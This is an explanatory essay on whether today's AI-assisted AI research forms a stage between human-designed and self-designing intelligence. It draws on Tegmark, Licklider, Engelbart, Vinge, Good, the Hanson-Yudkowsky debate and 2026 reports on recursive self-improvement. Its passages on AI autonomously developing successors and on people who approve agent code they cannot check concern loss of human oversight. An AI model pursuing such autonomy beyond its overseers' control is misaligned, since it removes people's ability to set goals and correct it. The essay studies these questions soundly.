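# The transitional stage between human-designed and self-designing intelligence

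## Three stages of life, and the gap between the second and the third

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts life into three classes by how much of itself it can design. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, can design no part of itself. Life 2.0, which includes people, can design much of what it knows and can do, but not the body it is born with. Life 3.0, a future kind of life, would design its body too.

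Nothing alive today belongs to that last class. But people now do part of their thinking with artificial intelligence (AI), and AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. One could call this a transitional stage, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI while people still set the goals, judge the results and run the physical industry. Whether that name fits the present depends on what Tegmark meant by design and on how people make AI systems.

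### Tegmark's classification

Tegmark wants a definition of life that does not rule out machines or extraterrestrials from the start, so he drops requirements such as being composed of cells. In *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, a book extract published in Scientific American, he defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. A bacterium that copies its DNA creates no new atoms but arranges other atoms in the same pattern, so it is replicating information. On this view, life is a self-replicating information-processing system. Its hardware is the matter it consists of, and its software is the information that determines how it behaves and how its hardware is built.

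His example of Life 1.0 is a bacterium that swims toward sugar. It has a sensor for the sugar concentration around it and propeller-shaped flagella to swim with. A simple rule may connect the two: if the reading is lower than a couple of seconds ago, reverse the flagella to change direction. Its DNA specifies both its hardware (the sensor and flagella) and its software (the rule), so the bacterium never learns the rule. That DNA evolved by natural selection, through trial and error over many generations.

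Humans are Life 2.0. Their hardware also evolved, but they learn most of their software after birth. A pupil who picks French over Spanish installs one software module in her brain instead of another. Tegmark argues that a creature with human abilities has to acquire most of its software this way because its DNA can't hold enough information. No infant could be born speaking perfect English, for example. He estimates that the connections between neurons in an adult brain store roughly 100 terabytes, about a hundred thousand times more than the one gigabyte or so stored in human DNA.

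Learning also lets Life 2.0 adapt faster. Bacteria may evolve resistance to an antibiotic over many generations, while a girl who learns that she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once. Through speech and writing, people can also pass on what they have learned, so that it survives after they die. Human DNA has not changed dramatically in 50,000 years, but the knowledge stored in brains, books and computers has grown enormously.

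Tegmark uses "design" fairly loosely. He grants that family and teachers design most of a child's curriculum, and a pupil who chooses to learn French does not set any of her synapses herself. Requiring an AI system to write every part of itself before it counts as designing its own software would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than Tegmark applies to people.

Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software. In *Life 3.0*, an interview for Arizona State University's Ask Biologist podcast, Tegmark said it "of course, doesn't exist yet". He calls the boundaries between his stages slightly fuzzy. Mice might count as 1.1, since they learn many things but have no language, and most of what they learn disappears when they die. Today's humans might count as 2.1, since they can fit themselves with pacemakers, artificial knees and cochlear implants, but they cannot grow ten times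 taller or acquire a brain a thousand times bigger. Axios' *Life's third act* (2017) reported that he sees similar medical implants as evidence that life is already inching toward the third stage.

Impett objects in *Prometheus Wired* that Tegmark's whole taxonomy depends on a complete separation of hardware and software, a feature of today's computers that Tegmark carries over to living things. The objection has some force for brains, where learning physically alters the connections between cells and there is no separate program to extract. It has much less force for AI, the one case where the third stage is a realistic prospect. An AI model is a file that engineers can copy from one set of chips to another, so the hardware and software halves of Tegmark's test can be assessed separately.

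Even if the stages are only marks on a continuum, the decimals leave a gap. Tegmark's version 2.1 is about bodies, so it doesn't cover someone who works out an argument with the help of a chatbot. Her body is unchanged, but some of the software she reasons with now runs on a company's computers, and she did not design it or learn it. Version 2.1 also doesn't cover an AI system that writes the code to train the next AI system. That system designs software, but for a successor rather than itself, on instructions from people, and on chips that other people made.

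### How people make an AI system

The systems behind chatbots are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Making one takes algorithms, data, computing power and the chips that supply it.

Researchers first choose an architecture, meaning the layout of the network's calculations, and a learning procedure for adjusting the weights. Engineers then collect and filter the data, which is mostly text, code and images produced by people, though other AI systems generate a growing share. In the first round of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment. The learning procedure compares the prediction with the actual fragment and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Further rounds reward the model for helpful answers, or for solving problems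 whose solutions a computer can check.

People design a model's training procedure and choose its training material, but they don't write its weights by hand. The model's abilities develop through training, much as a pupil's French develops through a course.

All of this runs for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Firms such as Nvidia and Google design the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Builders construct the data centres, and utilities supply the electricity. *AI in 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, covers investment and energy as well as computing power, data and hardware. It names chips and energy as supply bottlenecks that could slow the growth.

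Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work of an AI company into engineering and research in *When AI builds itself*. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Until about 2023 people did all of this work. Then chatbots began to supply snippets of code, which people copied into their files. Coding agents, AI systems that act on a computer over many steps, later took on whole files, and agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. People still supply the goals. Anthropic has an incentive to present Claude as capable, but it says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement when choosing goals.

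To design its own software, an AI system would have to pick the experiments, write the training code, select the data, run the training, and decide whether the new model is better than the old one. To design its own hardware, it would have to produce the plans for the chips and the machines around them. Tegmark's third stage requires only design, but his definition of life also requires replication, and a system cannot replicate without people if they run the factory that makes its chips.

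### AI that improves AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems. It includes quite different jobs, such as developing ideas, writing code, running experiments, preparing data and training models. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides this work into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI systems automate it. It presents the list as a first attempt and asks readers to report missing tasks. Even a rough list is useful, because "AI does AI research" can mean that AI does one of these tasks or all of them.

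AI can augment such work, by helping a person do a task faster or better, or automate it, by doing the task while a person at most sets the goal and checks the result. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns something, works on a task over several rounds or gets feedback. In a report that followed the September 2025 one, augmentation made up just over half of conversations in the Claude app. Automation dominated among businesses that connect their own programs directly to the model. The same model can be used either way, so the distinction describes how a person and a machine divide the work rather than how capable the machine is.

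Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI in a loop. Used loosely, the term covers loops that include people at every step. Anthropic uses it strictly, to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

The statistician I. J. Good set out this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

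The argument assumes, without saying so, that better designers keep finding improvements of a worthwhile size. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most promising target for opponents. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10% in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving like that, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%, however many generations there were. If every generation gained the full 10%, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as capable as the starting system. Good's conclusion depends almost entirely on which of these cases is closer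 to reality, and he could not settle that by argument in his paper.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) thinks the diminishing series is far more likely. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. His example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry kept it going only by adding large amounts of labour and capital, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. This is good evidence that progress would have slowed with a fixed number of researchers. It is weaker evidence against Good, because the number and quality of researchers also grow in his loop, and it remains open whether the difficulty or the research effort grows faster.

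Chalmers points out that the loop need not run through general intelligence. A narrower capacity is enough if it feeds on itself and other capacities people care about rise along with it. He suggests programming ability as a candidate, since people might create systems that program better than they do, and those systems might create better programmers in turn. He offered this as an illustration in 2010, but researchers can now measure it in present systems.

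### Measures of capability

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches last year's level with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. An AI system that discovers such a method can improve its successors without new chips, which is why arguments about self-improving software often depend on this quantity.

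METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR sets the length of each task by timing skilled people on it, and most of the tasks are in software. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person would, but it fails half of such tasks.

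Most other measures are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and they stop being useful once models score near the maximum. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models reach this point within months on tests that their makers meant to be challenging for years. One way to address this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so one can compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same tests.

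Anthropic reports that, on METR's measure, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours two years later. The horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. In the first half of 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. That is near the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure, so they are of little help in measuring any stronger model released since.

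## Earlier arguments that computer-aided thinking is an interim period

The idea that people and computers will think together until machines think better alone is older than the personal computer. In 1960 someone with a problem typically took it to a programmer and waited days for a printout. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, imagined a commander directing a battle on that schedule. He would formulate his problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and wait until the following week for the computer to calculate an answer in 47 seconds, by which time the battle would be over.

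Licklider, a psychologist who had moved into computing, wanted a machine that people could think with as they would with a colleague. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes species that depend on each other. The fig tree, for example, cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, and the tree is that insect's only source of food.

### Licklider's log and his interim

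Part of his case was a log of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as working time. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and once they were plotted he saw the relation at once. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the noise level in the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He also found, with some embarrassment, that he chose what to work on largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

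Licklider estimated that clerical work took up 85% of his thinking time, but he had timed only himself. He knew this was a poor sample, though he feared his case was typical and hoped it wasn't. If the figure is roughly right, it limits how much a purely clerical machine can help. If a computer did the 85% instantly and Licklider did the other 15% at his old pace, he would get through between six and seven times as much work, and a faster computer couldn't improve on that. This calculation leaves out the problems he never attempted because the clerical work put him off, and being able to attempt them might be the larger gain. To speed up his work further, the machine would have to take over some of the thinking.

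Licklider left most of the thinking to people. They would set the goals, form hypotheses, think of models, define criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that the program did not cover. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the routine work between decisions. It might also do some diagnosis and pattern matching, but in a clearly secondary role. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", so he may not have considered even that part permanent.

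Licklider distinguished this partnership from two other ways of combining people and machines. In one, a machine extends a person's arm or eye, and the person supplies all the initiative. In the other, engineers try to automate a whole system and fall short, so people stay on to do the parts that couldn't feasibly be automated. Licklider suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines", and remarked that the people in them are there more to help than to be helped. The difference is easy to miss from outside. A programmer who spends her day approving code from an AI agent is a partner in Licklider's sense if she decides what is worth building and can tell good work from bad, but she is working in a humanly extended machine if she approves whatever comes because company rules require a signature.

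Licklider argued that the partnership between people and computers would be temporary. He conceded to AI enthusiasts that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day. A program on an IBM 704 was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar errors. But such programs rivalled people only in restricted areas, while computers in general were already better than people at clerical work. He therefore expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though Licklider said the 15 might be 10 or 500.

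Licklider assigned hypotheses and models to people, and this part of his argument has aged worst. He observed that instructions to computers specify courses of action, while instructions to people specify goals. He expected computers eventually to work out their own procedures for stated goals, but in 1960 he could point only to demonstrations in principle. Today's coding agents take goals and plan the steps themselves. Machines therefore now do much of what Licklider reserved for people, although people still choose most of the goals and make the final judgement.

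### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, argued that intelligence was unlikely to be the limit on what a given person could achieve. He made this argument in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. It gives some reason to doubt that the remaining 15% in Licklider's log is a fixed human core.

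His reason was that people rarely apply their native abilities directly to a complicated problem. Someone with all our senses and intelligence, but none of our cultural background, could not drive a car through traffic or request a book from a library. Culture supplies what Engelbart called augmentation means, and he sorted them into four classes:

- artefacts, which are physical objects for handling things or symbols
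- language, meaning the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them
- methodology, the procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems
- training, which brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they work

Engelbart treated a human, and the language, artefacts and methodology in which the human is trained, as a single system that he called H-LAM/T. In this system, large tasks consist of smaller ones, down to the muscle movements in a pencil stroke. The person does some of these tasks alone, an artefact does others alone, and many involve both. Because the parts depend on each other, a change in one makes changes in others worthwhile. For example, a writer who can easily cut and paste text may start to draft differently.

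Engelbart illustrated the system with an imaginary architect, who works at a three-foot-wide screen with a computer he calls his "clerk". He enters a floor slab and some walls, and the clerk shows him the building from any side. It calculates that one window will reflect strong sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He can store the design and the thinking behind it on a tape that a builder or another architect can explore and annotate. The architect comes up with the ideas for the building, and the clerk does a great deal of checking.

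Engelbart cared more about the plan for getting there than about any single device. He proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He wanted the first prototype to help with computer programming because more effective programmers could build a better second one. He called this strategy bootstrapping, and it made the developers of each tool its first serious users. *Historic Firsts*, a page from the Doug Engelbart Institute, notes that his awards mostly honoured inventions such as the mouse, although technology was not the main focus of his research.

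Engelbart argued that a person's effectiveness depends on the whole system, and that people can go on improving most of it for a long time. A more effective team is also better at improving the system, so he concluded that the gains should build on one another. He did not estimate how much of each gain goes toward making further gains. This matters because even huge gains may do little to produce more. He compared the possible gains in intellectual effectiveness to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats, but driving to work instead of riding a horse does not make an engineer much better at designing cars.

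Engelbart also describes a system in which only the person is trained. A language model is trained too, and it uses language and methods, so the artefact now has much of what he attributed to the person. The system can therefore be improved without improving what a person can do with it. This makes bootstrapping easier than he supposed, but it weakens his assumption that people become more capable in the process.

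### Vinge's other road to superhuman intelligence

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to last until machines surpassed people. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, suggested in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the partnership might itself become superhuman. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress accelerates and existing models of the future stop working.

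Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are superhumanly intelligent on their own. Large computer networks and their users might together become superhumanly intelligent. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification (IA), in contrast to AI.

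In the argument for intelligence amplification (IA), any improvement in people's ability to get or communicate information is, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Building up from people should also be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, whereas AI researchers would have to work out what people are and then reproduce all of it in machines.

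Vinge proposed some modest projects that engineers could begin at once and others, which would alter the mind itself, that nobody knew how to do. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, and decision-support systems in which the user and the program guide each other. He also considered direct links to the brain. A connection of 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who would otherwise depend on menu-driven interfaces. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still, and Vinge suggested starting with animal embryos, whose brains could grow around it.

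Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be the safer approach, but he gave up that hope. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than a human one, because humans have millions of years of evolved rivalry.

The success of neural networks casts most doubt on Vinge's claim that IA is easier than AI. AI researchers did not need to understand what people are. They trained networks on human writing, which gave them many of the results of human thought without a theory of the brain or a direct connection to one. Vinge's comparison left out this shortcut. The shortcut does not make IA a failure, since he counted the internet as part of IA and thought it might reach the singularity before anything else on his list. He also expected work on AI to be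 useful for IA, and the reverse. Someone who reasons with a chatbot is using both, so it is hard to classify what she is doing as one or the other.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on why Engelbart did not take off

According to *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, Engelbart received research funding after his 1962 report and set up a research centre to try his plan. In 1968 he and his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Forty years later, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued on blogs about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. They used Engelbart's work as a test case. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

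Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools for improving one another. The company keeps its main advances to itself and uses each version of the tools to build the next. It emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Cycles of tools improving tools are real, Hanson wrote, but their bursts of growth usually run out quickly. In all of human history, no more than three have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Engelbart was the person he knew who had come closest to carrying out UberTool's plan. Hanson's argument goes roughly like this:

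1. Engelbart's team had nearly everything the plan calls for. He saw early that computer tools could improve one another, foresaw in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team that built them for years.
2. The team came nowhere near displacing the rest of the industry. Its tools did not seem to make it radically productive even at improving its tools.
3. A small AI project that hopes to improve itself into dominance is relying on the same mechanism.

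Unless someone can name a relevant difference, then, there is little reason to expect the AI project to run away either. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson posed this as a question to the other side, not as a proof. His own explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He thought that even a trip through time to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much.

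One team is weak evidence for such a general claim. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed, so the experiment ended after about a decade. He also made his work public, while UberTool's plan depends on secrecy. But if the team's productivity had been compounding, its funders would probably have noticed by 1970.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's tools did not set off runaway growth, but he denied that an AI would have to fail for the same reasons. His reply uses k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. For tools, k is the amount of further improvement each improvement leads to.

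Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's k was far below 1 because the creative work stayed in human brains. Most of the work of writing or inventing happens in mental processes that people cannot observe in themselves, and a word processor does not help with those. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, a tool he expected to make the writer 20% more productive would add only 2%. His plans also assumed users of roughly his own ability, which no software could give to an average user.

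Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small team makes very little of the technology it uses. If the team produces 1% of the progress it depends on, making it 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. With the 2% gain from the writing example, the speedup is only 0.02%. Yudkowsky made these numbers up as an illustration, and he admitted that his diagnosis of Engelbart relied on reading heavily between the lines of a single paper.

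Yudkowsky argues that runaway growth needs a k above 1, and that k stays below 1 as long as brains do the creative work and the outside world supplies nearly everything else. Both conditions held for Engelbart, so his failure was to be expected. The same reasoning applies to an AI project only if both conditions hold there too. Yudkowsky said that the case would be different if the tool were a mind that could automate more and more of the world's intellectual labour. He joked that if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, there might have been "a situation on our hands".

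Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s. He also asked why only changes to the mind should be called "recursive", since every new thing that people learn to change adds to the possibilities for growth. Yudkowsky answered that a gain counts only to the extent that it goes into better tools for making tools, and that most office work contributes nothing to that.

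Yudkowsky has the better case on this point. A law firm that drafts contracts twice as fast with a chatbot does not get a better chatbot as a result, whereas an AI company whose model writes training code for the next model may well get a better model. But Hanson's objection has some merit, because the law firm pays for the chatbot, and the AI company can spend that money on chips and researchers. Part of the ordinary economy's gains therefore go to AI research, though more slowly.

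Today's AI systems call Yudkowsky's premise about the brain into question because they write arguments and code and suggest experiments, the kind of work he thought no word processor could do. But people are still part of the process because, by Anthropic's account, Claude's judgement about goals is not yet good enough.

Hanson's premise that a self-improving project still depends on the outside world has held up much better. He noted that Engelbart would still have needed Intel for chips and the electric company for power. AI companies likewise depend on TSMC, ASML and utilities. Hanson's claim that progress takes thousands of small insights is harder to assess. AI agents can plausibly find many of these insights by running tests and fixing faults, but it is less clear that they can replace the users who discover what a tool is good for.

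Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly asked whether one group could get far ahead of the rest of the world, which a transitional stage does not require. Hanson thought that farming and industry had left their winners less dominant than earlier innovations had, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. If AI methods leak in the same way, progress could speed up for everyone at once, with no single company far ahead. Yudkowsky granted that the computer mouse took over the world, but slowly, as part of ordinary economic growth.

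### Dates and speeds

None of these arguments includes a rate of progress, so the dates had to come from elsewhere, and most have been inaccurate. The Air Force group expected machines to do much military thinking on their own by 1980, but they did not. Licklider also reported that several organisations were willing to build a machine that recognised 2,000 spoken words within five years. Two or three years earlier, the estimate for sizeable vocabularies had been ten or fifteen years. He attributed the drop partly to the help that computers were giving to speech research. This was therefore an early forecast that relied on better tools to speed up the science, but the work took much longer than five years.

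Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Yet he described a 1992 workshop where some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power, while others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every two years, the difference between those estimates amounts to more than 46 years of progress.

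Licklider's range is the only safe one. He estimated five years of development followed by 10 to 500 years of use, so the interim would end between 1975 and 2465, a range too wide for planning.

Hanson and Yudkowsky gave no dates in their exchange about Engelbart, but they had the same difficulty with speed. Whether k is above or below 1 depends on how much more productive computers make the people who build them, and neither man offered a measurement of this. Yudkowsky said he had picked 10% to be generous, and Hanson plainly thought that was far too low.

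## What would make the present a stage of its own

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that self-improving AI did not exist yet, but that the field had reached the stage of AI that improves "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, which quotes him, reports that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress.

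Clark may have meant "stage" casually. Describing a year in a technology's history does not show that it belongs to a distinct period, and the years between two periods may just be a gradual change from one to the other. It therefore helps to define what would count as a stage before asking whether the present is one.

### Four criteria

A stage between Life 2.0 and Life 3.0 should have markers for its start and end, a dynamic that differs from what comes before and after, and enough duration to matter. These criteria are modeled on Tegmark's second stage, Life 2.0, which began with learning and would end with self-designed bodies. During that stage, knowledge has changed much faster than genes for tens of thousands of years. The criteria are only a proposal, but if any one were dropped, almost any period would probably qualify.

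The marker of entry should be observable and strict enough to exclude 1960, since computers already helped researchers build better computers in Licklider's day. The move from chatbots to coding agents is a better marker than that kind of help, because a chatbot's snippet saves a programmer some typing, while an agent takes over a task. Anthropic dates this move in its own work to 2025, so by this marker the company entered the stage that year, though this is the company's own account.

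Another possible marker is speed. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* sorts AI systems by how much they accelerate the labour in AI R&D. A fivefold acceleration means that the AI is as useful to a company as having its employees work five times faster. The stage might begin at twofold, for example. This marker applies however people and machines split the work, but it is hard to measure because no company can repeat the same year with and without AI. It also covers only labour. If the staff work five times faster but wait just as long for experiments to finish running on the chips, research speeds up by less than five times.

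There is more agreement about when the stage would end. Yang, interviewed in Der Spiegel (2026), says today's systems fall short of genuine recursive self-improvement because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and because the AI is not good enough at evaluating its own results, so developers have to check its code line by line. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, puts the top boundary of its autonomy scale in a similar place. At level 4, AI plans and carries out work within objectives that people define, and at level 5 it also identifies the objectives. By these accounts, the stage would end when people stop contributing goals and judgement.

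A company can keep a person in charge long after her decisions have stopped making a difference, so its organisation chart may not show when the stage has ended. Such a company would have become one of Licklider's humanly extended machines. A better sign is whether projects turn out better when people overrule the AI than they otherwise would have. If they do, people are still contributing judgement. To find out, a company would have to choose at random which projects people may redirect, because they would otherwise redirect mostly the ones already in trouble. The stage would also end, without producing Life 3.0, if people handed over the goals and the judging but went on running the chip factories and power stations.

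A new mix of workers doesn't amount to a different dynamic unless progress itself also behaves differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, distinguishes exponential from hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth the rate is constant, so a quantity that grows tenfold this year grows tenfold again next year. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first tenfold gain took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit within two years. Genewein and colleagues think AI that speeds up AI research could produce hyperbolic growth, although in finite systems something usually slows it down long before it gets that far. They add that this feedback loop can be partial. AI that prepares better training data for its successors is plausibly one case already.

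Faster progress alone would not establish a new dynamic, because a company can buy it without changing how progress works. Investment in computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5-fold a year for a decade. A stricter test is whether the loop would keep accelerating if the supply of chips and people stopped growing.

People need time to notice a stage and to change their laws, careers or safety practices because of it, so six weeks would be too short. The number of times the self-improvement loop repeats also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model with a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. If that delay were six months, the loop would repeat only four times in two years.

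But a lot can happen in two years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, then round down. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in three years. If the stage began in 2025, it has lasted less than two years, and it is too early to say whether it will meet this criterion.

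### Stages on a continuum

One objection to Tegmark's decimals is that if there is a level for every decimal, 2.5 is no more special than 2.4, and neither deserves a name. Keating (2018) reviewed Tegmark's book for Physics Today in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*. Keating at first thought the decimal place superfluous, but then noticed that Tegmark does seem to mean a continuum of levels, and asks whether Life 3.1 really differs from Life 3.1415.

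Continuity doesn't rule out stages, though. A boundary on a continuum is worth drawing if something people care about changes near it. For example, evening civil twilight ends by convention when the sun's centre is six degrees below the horizon, a slightly arbitrary figure chosen because people outdoors start to need lamps around then. In AI development, one such change is in whether a person would notice a mistake. A programmer can read every line of a snippet she pastes in, but she probably won't read every line of a 10,000-line project that an agent has finished for her.

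Keating is right about the decimals themselves. Tegmark gives no unit for them, so although implants take humans from 2.0 to 2.1, nobody could work out what would take them to 2.2. Nor can a chatbot's ability to write code be measured on the same scale as implants. "Life 2.5" would therefore be a poor name for the present.

Genewein and colleagues raise a related doubt about the end of the transition. If AI progress keeps accelerating after AI reaches human level, there may be a series of transformative changes rather than the single one people expect. The end of the transitional stage would then be one boundary among several, and possibly not the most dramatic.

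### Iron, railways and AI

In a November 2026 post in his personal newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, says he finds it easier to think of technologies that have sped up their own development than of ones that haven't. He points out that railways carried the materials for building more railways, metalsmiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, and software engineers use software to write software. If AI speeds up its own development only as these technologies did, the present hardly needs to be treated as a separate stage.

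Ball calls this pattern weak recursion, meaning that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor. As far as he knows, that has never happened. Even humans don't qualify, because each generation passes on more knowledge to the next but does not design its children's brains.

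Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion on a large and quickly growing scale inside AI companies, but almost no evidence of strong recursion. After METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, he asked who had specified the tasks. He suspects it was very often human researchers pursuing objectives set by managers and executives. Ball has a stake in this debate, since he opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI and his employer relies on that use. But his distinction does not depend on his motives, and it matches the strict sense in which Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement".

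The problem is that weak recursion includes both a smith with an iron hammer and a hypothetical company where AI does everything except choose the objectives. Ball himself thinks weak recursion could make the best AI systems improve faster over the next year or so than they ever have. A transitional stage could therefore exist entirely within weak recursion, provided that weak recursion works differently with AI than with iron.

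The present may be a stage of its own because AI can take over some of the work of inventing its own improvements. An iron hammer helps a smith shape iron but is little help in working out why the last batch was brittle. Yudkowsky made much the same point about Engelbart's word processor, which left the creative part of the work to the writer. An AI agent can help work out why the last training run went badly, and a better agent should be better at it. Ordinary software falls somewhere in between, since a program that finds bugs in other programs does a little of the diagnosis too.

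Researchers can test whether AI becomes better at improving AI. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates product claims from process claims. A product claim says that the final system is better than the initial one. A process claim is about how the system improves, for example that gains accumulate from round to round, that a fresh run would produce them again, or that the system has become better at making improvements. Only the last of these is distinctively recursive, because a system can produce steady, repeatable gains without getting better at improving.

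Rising scores cannot establish the recursive claim. Suppose an agent raises its score from 40 to 50 in one round and from 50 to 65 in the next. The agent may have become a better improver, but the second round may also have used more computing power, or the system may have become easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a swap test to distinguish these explanations. Researchers give the earlier and later versions of the improver identical copies of a starting system and the same budget, then compare the resulting systems on tasks that neither version used while making its improvements.

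Few researchers have done this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the product on tasks that nobody had used to select it, but only 22% tested the results of two or more reruns of the whole loop. Twenty-six studies claimed to have a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, which usually favoured the new process, but only 4 compared earlier and later improvers from the same starting point with the same budget.

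There is therefore little published evidence for a distinct dynamic, but that is not evidence against one. AI companies may have better evidence that they have not published. They could run a swap test of their own by giving last year's model and this year's the same research project, code and number of chips, and seeing which produces the better successor. Iron would presumably fail such a test, because a better hammer would not help a smith discover better alloys much faster.

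### Which self improves

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. An improvement loop needs a signal that shows which changes are better, and something has to generate that signal and change it when necessary. Salvaggio says a model cannot yet generate signals of the same quality across the layers of its architecture. He compares a completely closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where the echoes build into noise. To avoid this, the loop needs varied input, and agents with the same training do not supply much variety.

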